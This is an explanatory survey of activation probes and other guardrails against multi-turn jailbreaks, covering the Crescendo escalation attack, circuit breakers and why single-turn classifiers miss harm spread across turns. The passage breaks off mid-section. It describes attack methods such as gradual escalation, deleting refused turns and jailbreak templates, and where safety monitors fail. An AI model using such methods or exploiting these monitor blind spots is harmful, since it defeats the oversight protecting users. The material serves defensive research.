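# Linear activation probes as guardrails against multi-turn jailbreaks

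## Activation probes, conversation state and how early detection is scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an attempt to get the forbidden output anyway. Refusal training fails often enough that operators add guardrails, which are separate checks that can block, flag or escalate an exchange. Many guardrails are themselves language models that classify the text of the conversation. An activation probe is a far smaller classifier that takes as input the numbers the chat model computes internally as it processes that text.

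Probes need little compute because they reuse activations the chat model has already computed. They are weak against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the attacker spreads a request over several turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) so that no single message reveals its purpose. Researchers have responded by training detectors on how activations change over a conversation, and by measuring how many turns before the harm occurs these detectors flag the conversation.

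### From text to a score

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it using the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's activation at a given layer is its vector after that layer. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) probes four models whose activations have between 5,120 and 8,192 entries each.

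A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation a by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

s = w·a + b

The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), then converts the score s into an estimated probability of harm between 0 and 1. The probe raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold.

The weights come from logistic regression. The developer collects activations from examples labelled harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0) and picks the w and b that minimize the average penalty, where the penalty is −log σ(s) for a harmful example and −log(1 − σ(s)) for a harmless one. The penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Training changes only w and b, not the language model.

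Suppose an activation had just two entries, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A harmful prompt with activation (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.82. A harmless prompt with activation (0.5, 1) scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags all points on the harmful prompt's side of the line 2a₁ − a₂ = 1. With a step size of 1, one training step on the harmful example adds 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 times its activation to the weights and 0.18 to b. The weights become roughly (2.27, −0.91), b becomes −0.82, and the example's probability rises to 0.89.

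When the activation has thousands of entries, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of many dimensions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) contrasts this with a non-linear probe, which first passes the activation through a small network layer and so gets a curved boundary. Several activation-based detectors for multi-turn attacks are non-linear. Kulkarni's main classifier, for example, is an ensemble of 300 decision trees.

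A probe also needs a readout position, meaning the token or tokens whose activations it scores. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. On attack methods represented in training, accuracy passed 80% for three of the five models and was at least 70% for the other two. When they held out one attack method at a time, mean accuracy was typically under 70% and often worse than chance. These results suggest that a probe can learn features specific to particular attacks without learning much about jailbreaks in general.

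*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of combining probe scores across tokens in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes were meant to flag any interaction that might lead to significant harm, not only jailbreaks. Plain and weighted averages over all tokens did best, and the last token alone did consistently badly. The probes used about a millionth of the compute of language-model classifiers with comparable accuracy. Still, at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes interactions, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

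The detection rate and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, with ties counted as half. AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold, which turns out to be harder in practice than ranking the scores well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC when moved from a base model to its successors, but a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another. On an independent prompt set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound harmful.

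### What a chat model carries from turn to turn

At each turn, the software around a chat model combines the earlier messages, the earlier replies and the newest message into one long text. The model either processes all of it again or reuses cached results for the older tokens, which gives essentially the same outcome. In both cases, the layers mix information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation at turn t already depends on turns 1 to t − 1. The model is stateful in this sense. Kulkarni takes one activation per user turn, at the last token of the conversation so far. *NeuroFilter* (2026) likewise extracts its activation after the model has processed the whole history up to turn t. The sequence of activations is the conversation's trajectory, and the change from one turn to the next is its drift.

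The model's activations depend on earlier turns, so a bland follow-up such as "and what comes after that?" produces different activations after a question about bread and after one about explosives. A probe at that position may be able to tell the two apart, whereas a classifier given only the follow-up cannot. However, the probe itself computes s from the current activation alone and keeps no record of earlier ones.

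### Jailbreaks spread over several turns

A typical attack starts with innocuous questions, moves towards the forbidden subject, and builds each request on the model's earlier replies. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a loop in *SoK*. The attacker chooses each query based on the dialogue so far, the model replies based on that query and the history, and the attack succeeds at the first turn where a judge's score for the output reaches a set threshold. They distinguish four patterns, which attackers can combine: escalating within one dialogue, revising the strategy after refusals, exploring several branches of a conversation in parallel, and splitting the goal across separate sessions to assemble the pieces elsewhere.

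In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people attack models whose defenses had reported single-digit attack success rates against automated single-turn attacks. The human attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. Scale AI, which did much of the work, released the results as the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, with 2,912 prompts across 537 jailbreaks, an average of about 5.4 prompts each. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) draws its attacks from the same 537 jailbreaks.

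In *Proprietary Problems*, a more recent study from the networking company Cisco dated 27 May 2026, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of the models.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
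|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Unlike the other models in the table, all three Amazon Nova models have lower multi-turn rates than single-turn rates, by 26 to 35 percentage points, so adding turns does not always help the attacker. Conley and Chang count attacks rather than conversations, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average, so GPT-5.4's figure does not mean that a quarter of conversations ended in harm. They chose prompts partly for difficulty and tested base models without the content filters of finished products. The figures date from May, and newer models have appeared since. The cohort also leaves out restricted systems such as Mythos Preview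 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which Cisco names in separate guidance for defenders.

Researchers disagree about why extra turns help. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues, according to which multi-turn jailbreaks are roughly equivalent to repeated single-turn attacks, with success after k attempts following A − B·e^(−ck). If so, a defender should mostly count attempts. The 2026 systematization by Li and colleagues reports contrary evidence from controlled comparisons, in which success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organized the intent across turns than on matched increases in context length or number of queries. Those comparisons cover only escalation and strategy revision, so the question remains open for branching and session-splitting attacks. The case for reading trajectories rather than counting suspicious messages is stronger if Li and colleagues are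 right.

### Three meanings of "single-turn"

Researchers call a probe "single-turn" for three separate reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

A message-only detector reads the latest message without the conversation history. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) tested message-only text classifiers on attacks against AI agents. Their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, never exceeded 0.26, even when a strong language model encoded the text. The test corpus deliberately spreads the signal across turns, so the result shows that these classifiers can miss such attacks, but not how often this matters in ordinary traffic. A baseline that read three consecutive turns recovered much of the signal. An activation probe has the same limitation only if the operator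 runs the model on the latest message alone.

A probe may instead be single-prompt-trained, meaning that it receives the history but its w and b were fitted on isolated prompts. The activation contains the information, but the training examples looked different, so the remedy is better training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes fail to generalize under important shifts between training and production, and their tests include multi-turn conversations. The failure need not be total. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) tested an ensemble of text classifiers with no multi-turn training on 2,400 conversations, each joined into a single input and cut off at 512 tokens where necessary. The ensemble reached an F1 of 0.704 with nine classifiers selected.

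Finally, a probe may be memoryless, meaning that it scores turn 5 without using anything it computed at turn 4. This can be true even if its input includes the conversation history and its training set contains conversations. In the two-entry example, a conversation might pass through the activations (0.2, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.8, 0.9). The scores are −1.6, −1.0 and −0.3, and the probabilities are 0.17, 0.27 and 0.43. No turn crosses 0.5, though the conversation moves towards the boundary at every step. A detector that stored earlier scores or activations could respond to this rise. In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticise existing guardrails for judging each turn independently.

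The labels can overlap. A message-only detector is usually also memoryless, and a probe trained on single prompts may or may not keep a running total when used on conversations. Even a detector that accumulates evidence within one session starts from nothing in the next, which an attacker can exploit by splitting the goal across sessions.

### Before, during or after the reply

A detector can raise an alarm at three moments within a turn. The first is before the reply's first token, when the detector has the history and the new user message. Yan and colleagues define their detection task at this point, and an alarm makes the model refuse. Nothing harmful has appeared yet, but the detector has to judge the reply without seeing any of it, and a question about a dangerous subject may well get a safe answer.

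During the reply, the detector can read the activations of the tokens the model generates, so its evidence includes the output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes linear probes that make a prediction at every token while the reply streams to the user. An alarm can stop the rest of the reply, although the user may already have read the beginning.

A classifier can judge the finished reply, which is the last and easiest of the three judgements. If the operator holds the reply back until the check is done, an alarm still prevents delivery, but the user waits longer. If the text has already streamed, the operator can use the alarm to log the exchange, suspend the account or stop the next turn.

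### Counting the turns gained

Detection lead is the number of turns by which an alarm precedes a reference turn, so a positive lead means an early alarm. Kulkarni uses the first user turn labeled adversarial as the reference. Yan and colleagues use the compliance point, which is the first turn at which the model's reply counts as harmful.

Take a six-turn conversation, with the alarm at turn 5.

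| Turn | User's message | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General question | Harmless |
| 2 | Related question | Harmless |
| 3 | Steers towards the forbidden subject | Harmless |
| 4 | First openly adversarial request | Refusal |
| 5 | Reframed request (alarm) | Harmless partial answer |
| 6 | Further push | Harmful: compliance point |

An alarm at turn 5 is late if measured from the first adversarial user turn, with a lead of 4 − 5 = −1, but early if measured from the compliance point, with a lead of 6 − 5 = +1. The first lead reflects how soon the detector recognizes intent, while the second reflects whether it raises the alarm before the model complies. If the model resists for longer, compliance comes later and the second lead increases, even though the detector has not improved.

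*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a third measure, the alarm turn divided by the total number of turns. In this example, an alarm at turn 5 of 6 scores 0.83. If the conversation had continued for four more turns, the same alarm would score 0.5 and look considerably earlier.

The compliance point also depends on how the replies are judged. Yan and colleagues use three classifiers and count a reply as harmful if at least two label it so. Under this rule, their detector has a mean lead of +1.11 turns on their main benchmark, whose dialogues average about five turns. If one vote is enough, the compliance point comes earlier and the lead drops to −1.53, which means the detector warns after compliance on average. If all three must agree, the lead rises to +1.54. Their detector stays ahead of the others they tabulate under every rule.

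A lead of zero is also ambiguous, because lead is counted in whole turns. An alarm before the first token of the compliant reply prevents all of the harm and an alarm after the last token prevents none of it, but both score zero. A mean lead is hard to interpret without the share of attacks detected, since no lead can be calculated for an attack that never triggers the alarm. A detector that flags every conversation at turn 1 would achieve the largest possible lead under any of these definitions, which is why Yan and colleagues pair lead with the false positive rate.

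### False alarms per turn and per conversation

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, where a case may be a turn or a whole conversation. Many detectors follow an "any turn" rule, under which one alarm at any turn flags the conversation. Kulkarni uses this rule, and Yan and colleagues use it to score the guardrails they compare against. Under this rule, a low false positive rate per turn can produce a high rate per conversation. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations (1 − 0.99²⁰). To hold the rate per conversation at 1%, the rate per turn would have to fall to about 0.05%.

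Treating turns as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring turns share most of their history. A nurse's long conversation about overdoses may set off several false alarms while thousands of other conversations set off none. If the false alarm rate still averages 1% per turn, the share of 20-turn conversations flagged could be anywhere from 1%, if the false alarms all fall in the same conversations, to 20%, if no conversation has more than one. Finding the actual share requires testing on whole conversations.

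The same inflation occurs inside a single reply, where a probe may score hundreds of tokens. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages scores over consecutive tokens so that one spuriously high activation cannot flag an entire exchange.

The length of the harmless test conversations therefore matters, because short ones make any detector with an "any turn" rule look better than it is. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* matches its 2,000 harmless conversations, drawn from real user traffic, to the turn lengths of the human jailbreaks. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) counts false alarms per session, on about 1,000 chats of 2 to 16 user turns. One of its detectors flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of these chats, depending on which version of the paper's benchmark was used to set the threshold. In an earlier sample of 120 sessions, another detector flagged every one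 because its threshold was carried over from a different dataset.

When attacks are rare, false-positive rates of this size produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks. If it also flags 18% of harmless conversations, about one alarm in 200 is real. At 1%, about one in twelve is. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using their probes as the first filter in a cascade, where an alarm triggers a check that takes more compute, so a false alarm uses computing time instead of interrupting the user.

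## Microsoft's Crescendo experiment: why classifiers trained on single turns fail

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft found evidence that a classifier trained on single prompts can fail badly on conversations, even though the activations it reads depend on the earlier turns. They presented the study, *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025. They took harmful replies from successful jailbreaks and measured how a classifier's labels for the same words changed as more of the preceding conversation entered the model's context.

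### The attack

Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024, escalates gradually within one dialogue. Each message builds on what the model has just written, so the attacker rarely has to name the goal. One conversation in the Microsoft study starts with military history and ends at the fourth turn with a five-word question that refers to the dangerous object only as "them". If the model refuses, the attacker can delete the refused turn and try another wording. The attack requires no access to the model's internals, and a person can carry it out by hand.

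### Circuit breakers, and how much Crescendo gets past them

Bullwinkel and colleagues attacked two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One was the ordinary release, which has standard refusal training. The other had been fine-tuned (trained further) with circuit breakers, a defense that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Yan and colleagues also use circuit breakers as a baseline for early detection.

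Circuit breakers change the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the ones that used to produce that text. Zou and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the original model and run both copies on the same examples. On harmful replies, the training penalty is

max(0, cos(a_new, a_old))

where cos is the cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the old activation is (3, 4), a new activation of (4, 3) incurs a penalty of 0.96 and a new activation of (4, −3) incurs none. On ordinary text, the penalty is the distance between the new and old activations, which keeps the model useful. The harmful-text penalty has all the weight at the start of training and half of it at the end.

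The circuit breaker set contains the harmful examples. The retain set contains the ordinary ones, including instructional chats, requests that only sound harmful and, for Llama, refusals. A model with circuit breakers may produce nonsense if it starts on a harmful reply. When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked such a model for a blog post promoting self-harm, it produced a long string of repeated words and symbols. It refused four other direct requests normally.

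In single-turn tests of Llama-3-8B by Zou and colleagues, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%, a relative reduction of about 90%. The tests covered plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack that Zou and colleagues had not trained against. Bullwinkel and colleagues then automated Crescendo, using one language model to write the attacker's messages and another to judge the replies. Each attempt could use up to ten turns and ten deletions. The judge scored 64.2% of attempts as successful against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the circuit-breaker model, a relative reduction of about 16%.

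The two tests used different requests and different judges, so the difference between 3.8% and 54.2% only roughly measures the effect of the extra turns. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, also argued that the original tests may have overestimated the defense's robustness to one class of attack. The direction of the difference is less doubtful, because *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark that compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful intents, also shows higher success rates for the multi-turn versions. Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

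Success rates vary widely between objectives. The table shows the five that Bullwinkel and colleagues went on to study in detail.

| Attack objective | Ordinary model | Circuit-breaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Manual for a Molotov cocktail | 55.6% | 7.1% |
| Blog post promoting self-harm | 68.8% | 38.5% |
| Methamphetamine recipe | 23.5% | 23.1% |
| Phishing email | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Converting a firearm to fully automatic | 52.9% | 62.5% |

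Crescendo's success rates for the other five objectives range from 23.1% to 94.4% against the circuit-breaker model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report 20 attempts per objective and model, but most of their rates are not multiples of 5%, so some attempts seem to be missing from the count. With so few attempts, the rise for firearms is probably noise. The fall for Molotov cocktails is less likely to be noise, and it suggests that circuit breakers stop some Crescendo attacks.

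### Scoring the same reply with more and more history

The automated judge's verdicts didn't always match Bullwinkel and colleagues' definition of a successful jailbreak, so for the main experiment they carried out five Crescendo attacks by hand against the circuit-breaker model and checked the results against written criteria. The same conversations also work against the ordinary version of the model.

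Write a conversation as p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, …, pₙ, rₙ, where each p is a user prompt and each r is the model's reply. The final reply, rₙ, contains the harmful material. The researchers kept rₙ fixed and gave the model only the last k pairs:

- k = 1: pₙ, rₙ
- k = 2: pₙ₋₁, rₙ₋₁, pₙ, rₙ
- k = n: the whole conversation

At this stage, the researchers run the model on the existing text without generating anything new and record its activations at every token of rₙ. Because rₙ is the same for every k, any change in these activations must come from the text before it.

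The classifiers thus use activations from the whole final reply, whereas many other detectors use those from one token at the end of the prompt. For the ordinary model, the researchers used the last layer, because harmful and harmless examples generally separate better in later layers. For the circuit-breaker model, they used layer 20, one of the layers that Zou and colleagues had targeted in fine-tuning. Each activation has 4,096 entries.

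Bullwinkel and colleagues used only single-turn training data. They ran 2,400 prompt-reply pairs from the circuit breaker set and 2,400 from the retain set through each model. Each token in a reply was one training example, labelled harmful or harmless according to the set it came from. They trained the classifiers on 80% of the examples and tested them on the other 20%.

Microsoft's classifiers are small neural networks, not linear probes. Each activation passes through a layer of 64 units and then a layer of 32 before the network outputs a label. The network has about 264,000 parameters, while a linear probe on the same activation would have 4,097. Test accuracy was 0.997 for the ordinary model and 0.999 for the circuit-breaker model.

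Those accuracies probably overstate how well the classifiers work. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a random split over tokens, so tokens from the same reply, which share a context, can end up in both the training and test sets. For the circuit-breaker model, a second reason is that Zou and colleagues had fine-tuned it to represent these two datasets differently.

In both models, the classifiers tended to label a smaller share of each Crescendo reply's tokens harmful as the researchers added turns to the context. The share usually dropped sharply from k = 1 to k = 2. The exception was the firearm conversation, which has seven turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the circuit breaker set may not cover this kind of harm. With the whole conversation in context, the tokens of the harmful replies were closer to the harmless training data than to the harmful training data.

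The researchers used principal component analysis to plot the activations along the two directions in which they vary most. The plots show the same movement, clearly for the circuit-breaker model and slightly for the ordinary one, where the two directions capture only 6.7% of the variation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that Crescendo works because each prompt lacks explicitly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a region typical of harmless text and the model complies. Its reply then becomes context for the next prompt. By the last turn, the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the forbidden material, and the activations are still in the harmless region.

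### Replacing the history

A longer history contains more text than a shorter one, includes more of the model's own writing, and surrounds the final request with innocent material. To find out which of these differences matters, the researchers scored the same final replies after changing the history before them.

The researchers also pasted the whole history, including the model's replies, into a single user prompt. The classifiers labelled nearly the same share of tokens harmful as in the normal conversation. This rules out the explanation that the model gives its own earlier words more weight than the user's. Dividing the text into turns hardly affects these classifiers, so one long message with the same content should mislead them just as well. When the circuit-breaker model generated new answers to the five pasted conversations, it complied with four and refused the one about firearms.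 Pasting in a conversation is not a practical attack, because the attacker would have to supply the model's side of it.

Another variant kept the normal turns but masked the model's earlier replies, so that only the user's prompts could influence the final reply. In some conversations, such as the methamphetamine one, the share labelled harmful went up, so the earlier replies had been pushing the activations towards the harmless side. In others the masking had much less effect, so the model's own replies don't explain every case. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's prompts were mainly responsible in those conversations, but they did not test this by masking the prompts instead.

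Finally, the researchers replaced the conversation history with the blunt request and kept the same reply. The share of replies labelled harmful rose significantly and consistently. The wording of the replies alone therefore can't explain why the classifiers labelled most of them harmless after a Crescendo conversation. Their output seems to depend heavily on how openly the user asked, but a guardrail on replies needs to respond to what the reply contains.

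The researchers did not test unrelated harmless turns before the final request, so any long, innocent preamble might lower the share of replies flagged as harmful. They also did not score harmless conversations of similar length, so we can't tell whether harmful replies still score higher than harmless ones. If they do, a lower threshold might restore much of the lost detection.

### What five conversations can support

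The evidence comes from five conversations, one attack method and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. All five attacks succeeded, so there are no failed attacks to compare them with when checking whether low harmfulness scores go together with compliance. The results show that near-perfect accuracy on single turns does not guarantee good performance on conversations, but they provide little evidence of how often classifiers fail or how the failure varies between models.

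The result also may not apply to linear probes. Zou and colleagues compared a linear probe with a neural network the same size as the Microsoft team's, training both on the same data and using each to stop a reply as soon as any token looked harmful. Across five single-turn settings on Llama-3-8B, with attackers who did not know about the probes, average attack success fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the linear probe and to 6.8% with the network. At the thresholds used, both refused 6.2% of a set of ordinary user requests. The linear probe was thus only slightly weaker on familiar kinds of input. Either could do better on unfamiliar kinds, because a linear probe can't draw a curved boundary but may, for the same reason, overfit less to the training data.

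Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the share of tokens labelled harmful, not whether a guardrail would have flagged the reply. Suppose that share falls from 60% to 5% (invented figures). A guardrail that averages over the reply may miss the attack. A guardrail that follows the "any token" rule would still catch it, because it stops at the first token labelled harmful, but it would also raise more false alarms.

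The experiment also used activations from reply tokens, which mix the effect of the request with that of the answer. It doesn't show whether activations at the end of the user's message would carry a clearer or weaker signal.

### Absent from the activations, or missed by the classifier

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the models represent Crescendo replies as more benign than harmful. Their measurements directly show only that classifiers trained on single turns label most of the tokens harmless. The difference matters because training a probe on conversations can help only if the activations hold some trace of the harm.

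The two-entry probe from the previous section, with weights (2, −1) and constant −1, shows how a classifier can miss information in the activations. Suppose that in long conversations harmful replies have activations near (0.5, 2) and harmless replies near (0.5, 0.2). The probe gives the harmful replies a 0.12 probability of being harmful and the harmless ones 0.45, so it flags neither and ranks them in the wrong order. The second entry alone separates the two groups, and a probe trained on conversations would learn to use it.

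This is a case of distribution shift, in which a classifier is used on data that differ from its training data. Zou and colleagues had seen a milder form with single-turn attacks. When they trained circuit breakers on one category of harm, the protection against other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the first. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers may be responding to some other difference between the training data and the Crescendo data, rather than to the model's internal representation of harm. They did not train a classifier on conversations, so they can't distinguish between these two explanations.

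A more recent study comes closer to doing so. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters against Crescendo and two other automated attack methods, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. Their detectors are linear. They average the activations of harmful examples and of harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and score a new activation by its projection on the resulting direction:

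v = mean(a_harmful) − mean(a_harmless), s = v·a

They computed one such direction from single prompts and another from the final turns of conversations, using 100 harmful goals and 100 harmless goals matched by topic. They then tested both directions on a separate set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals. They took the activations from the end of the user's message, not from the reply.

AUROC for separating harmful from harmless conversations was substantially higher in middle and late turns than in early ones, especially with the direction learned from conversations. It was highest when the model had the full history, and it generally fell when Husieva and Alvarez removed the history or compressed the conversation into one message. They conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm.

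Squeezing had an effect while pasting made almost no difference in the Microsoft experiment, possibly because the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the labels that a single-turn classifier gave to reply tokens, while Husieva and Alvarez measured how well a direction ranks conversations using activations from the user's side. A model could carry a clear signal of harm at the end of a prompt and still produce a reply whose tokens look harmless to a classifier trained elsewhere.

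The newer result also has limitations. The harmless test goals include how to cook a turkey and why Napoleon invaded Russia, while the harmful ones include phishing and bomb-making, so part of the separation may reflect subject matter. Husieva and Alvarez suggest that later turns may simply state the harmful intent more openly. The AUROC values don't show whether a threshold set on single prompts would still work. Because the study is correlational, it does not establish why the attacks succeed.

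On balance, the evidence suggests that activations carry usable information about the harm and that single-turn classifiers fail to detect it. This remains an inference for the reply tokens in the Microsoft experiment, because Husieva and Alvarez did not test them.

A model can also retain a signal of harm while it becomes less inclined to refuse. Husieva and Alvarez found that their harmfulness directions aligned only weakly with directions separating successful attacks from failed ones. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured Llama-3-8B's projection on a direction linked to refusal. It fell from 2.35 for a direct request to 0.13, 0.08 and −0.0081 over three turns, although harmless conversations also tend to have low values.

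Linear directions for other concepts can also change their meaning during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, mainly in Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They then inserted conversations before the questions and subtracted the non-factual answers' scores from the factual answers' scores, summed across questions. This margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the conversation's own subject, meaning that the regression overall scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Replaying a script written by another model was enough to produce the change.

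Lowering the threshold can't fix this kind of reversal, because the probe ranks the examples in the wrong order. Lampinen and colleagues studied factuality and, in a simpler test, ethics. Their result makes a similar reversal in harm probes plausible but doesn't demonstrate one.

Classifiers can be trained on conversations instead of single turns, but the choice of conversations matters. Lampinen and colleagues included one kind of misleading context in their training data, a game in which the model must give the opposite of each true answer, but the regression still failed on the other conversations. Similarly, Husieva and Alvarez found that directions learned from one attack method usually worked best on that method and transferred less well to others, particularly where X-Teaming was involved. A probe trained only on Crescendo conversations could therefore fail on a new attack method for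 much the same reason that single-turn classifiers fail on Crescendo.

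## Final-token probes: warning signs earlier in the prompt and later in the reply

A probe can also fail because it scores the wrong token. Many probes read only the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then. However, the model uses that activation mainly to choose the next token, and it may contain little information about a harmful request made several hundred words earlier. Some detectors therefore score the earlier tokens too, while others score the reply.

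### Harmful requests inside a wrapper

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested last-token probes on single-prompt jailbreaks and included no conversations, so its results apply to multi-turn attacks only by analogy. The analogy has some support, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that pasting a whole Crescendo history into one message barely changed their classifiers' labels.

The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, a safety system with two stages. In the first stage, a small classifier reads the activation at the last prompt token. The second stage, a component trained to produce refusals, runs only if the classifier flags the request, so it cannot catch requests the classifier misses.

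Doda used the released SafeSwitch probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained matching ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B. Each probe compresses the activation to 64 numbers and converts these into a safe or unsafe verdict. The training data contain plainly harmful prompts and benign prompts, but no jailbreaks. Doda created 900 jailbreak prompts for the test by inserting harmful requests that the probes had not seen into templates that add role play, obfuscation or special instructions. The harmless test prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions that sound dangerous.

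At a threshold of 0.5, the probes caught about 95% of the plain harmful requests. When the templates were added to those requests, the probes caught 72.2% on Llama, 86.9% on Mistral and 63.6% on OLMo. The templates seem to have caused the drop, since the probes also caught at least 96% of plain requests from two other collections. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the jailbreaks, but the probes already flagged between 23% and 36% of the XSTest prompts.

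A larger probe did not reliably help. When Doda widened the middle layer from 64 to 1,024 numbers, detection rose to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed on Mistral and fell to 55.7% on OLMo. Doda concludes that capacity is not the main problem. However, widening can't add capacity if the probe has no non-linear step between its two layers, because two linear layers in a row amount to a single weighted sum.

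Doda also subtracted the average last-token activation of the harmless training prompts from that of the missed jailbreaks. Only 2.4% to 3.5% of the resulting direction's squared length lies in the 64-dimensional space that the probe uses. The share would be about 1.6% (64/4,096) for a random direction in the full 4,096-dimensional space, and it is 9.0% to 12.6% for the direction separating harmful from harmless training prompts. The probe therefore picks up very little of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts. Some of that difference must come from the templates' length and style, so not all of it is a signal of harm.

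### Scoring every token

The same probe can score every token of the prompt instead of only the last. Doda did this for the missed jailbreaks in which the original request appeared word for word: 87 of 250 on Llama, 65 of 118 on Mistral and 127 of 328 on OLMo. In all of them, the probe's score rose above the threshold within the request and dropped below it by the end of the prompt. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998 and the score at the last token averaged 0.174. Harmful requests without a template kept a high score to the end.

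One possible remedy is max pooling, which gives a prompt the highest score of any of its tokens. It flagged every jailbreak on all three models, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest token score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 for the last token.

There are several likely reasons for this. The activation at each token reflects only the text up to that point. In "How do I kill a process that has frozen?", the probe scores "kill" before the model has processed the harmless object, "a process". The probe was also trained only on last-token activations, so activations from the middle of a prompt are unlike its training data. And every token scored adds another chance of a false alarm, as every turn does under the "any turn" rule.

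The false alarms also weaken the evidence from the missed jailbreaks. The probe gives at least one token a very high score in almost any prompt, so a high score inside a harmful request doesn't show that the probe detected harm. A better test, which Doda didn't run, would put harmless requests into the same templates and check whether they score lower.

Raising the threshold might help a little, because the raw scores could still rank jailbreaks above safe prompts even though the sigmoid squeezes all large scores towards 1. Doda reports no AUROC for the maximum score, which would show whether they do. Other detectors have done far better with similar rules. For example, Zou and colleagues' linear probe also acted on a single harmful-looking token, but it refused few ordinary requests. McKenzie and colleagues averaged scores over tokens, which dilutes isolated high scores, and the probes deployed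 at Google and Anthropic pool scores in other ways.

### Reading the prompt as a sequence

Doda's alternative uses the activations of all the user's tokens, in order. It reduces each activation to 64 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), then compares two hidden Markov models, one fitted to harmful training prompts and the other to harmless ones.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats a sequence as the output of a process that is always in one of a few states, two in this case. Each state has a typical range of values, and fixed probabilities govern the moves between states. We observe the values but not the states, so the model calculates the probability of a sequence by adding up all the paths through the states that could have produced it. For a prompt of T tokens with reduced activations z₁ to z_T, the score is

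s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁, …, z_T)]

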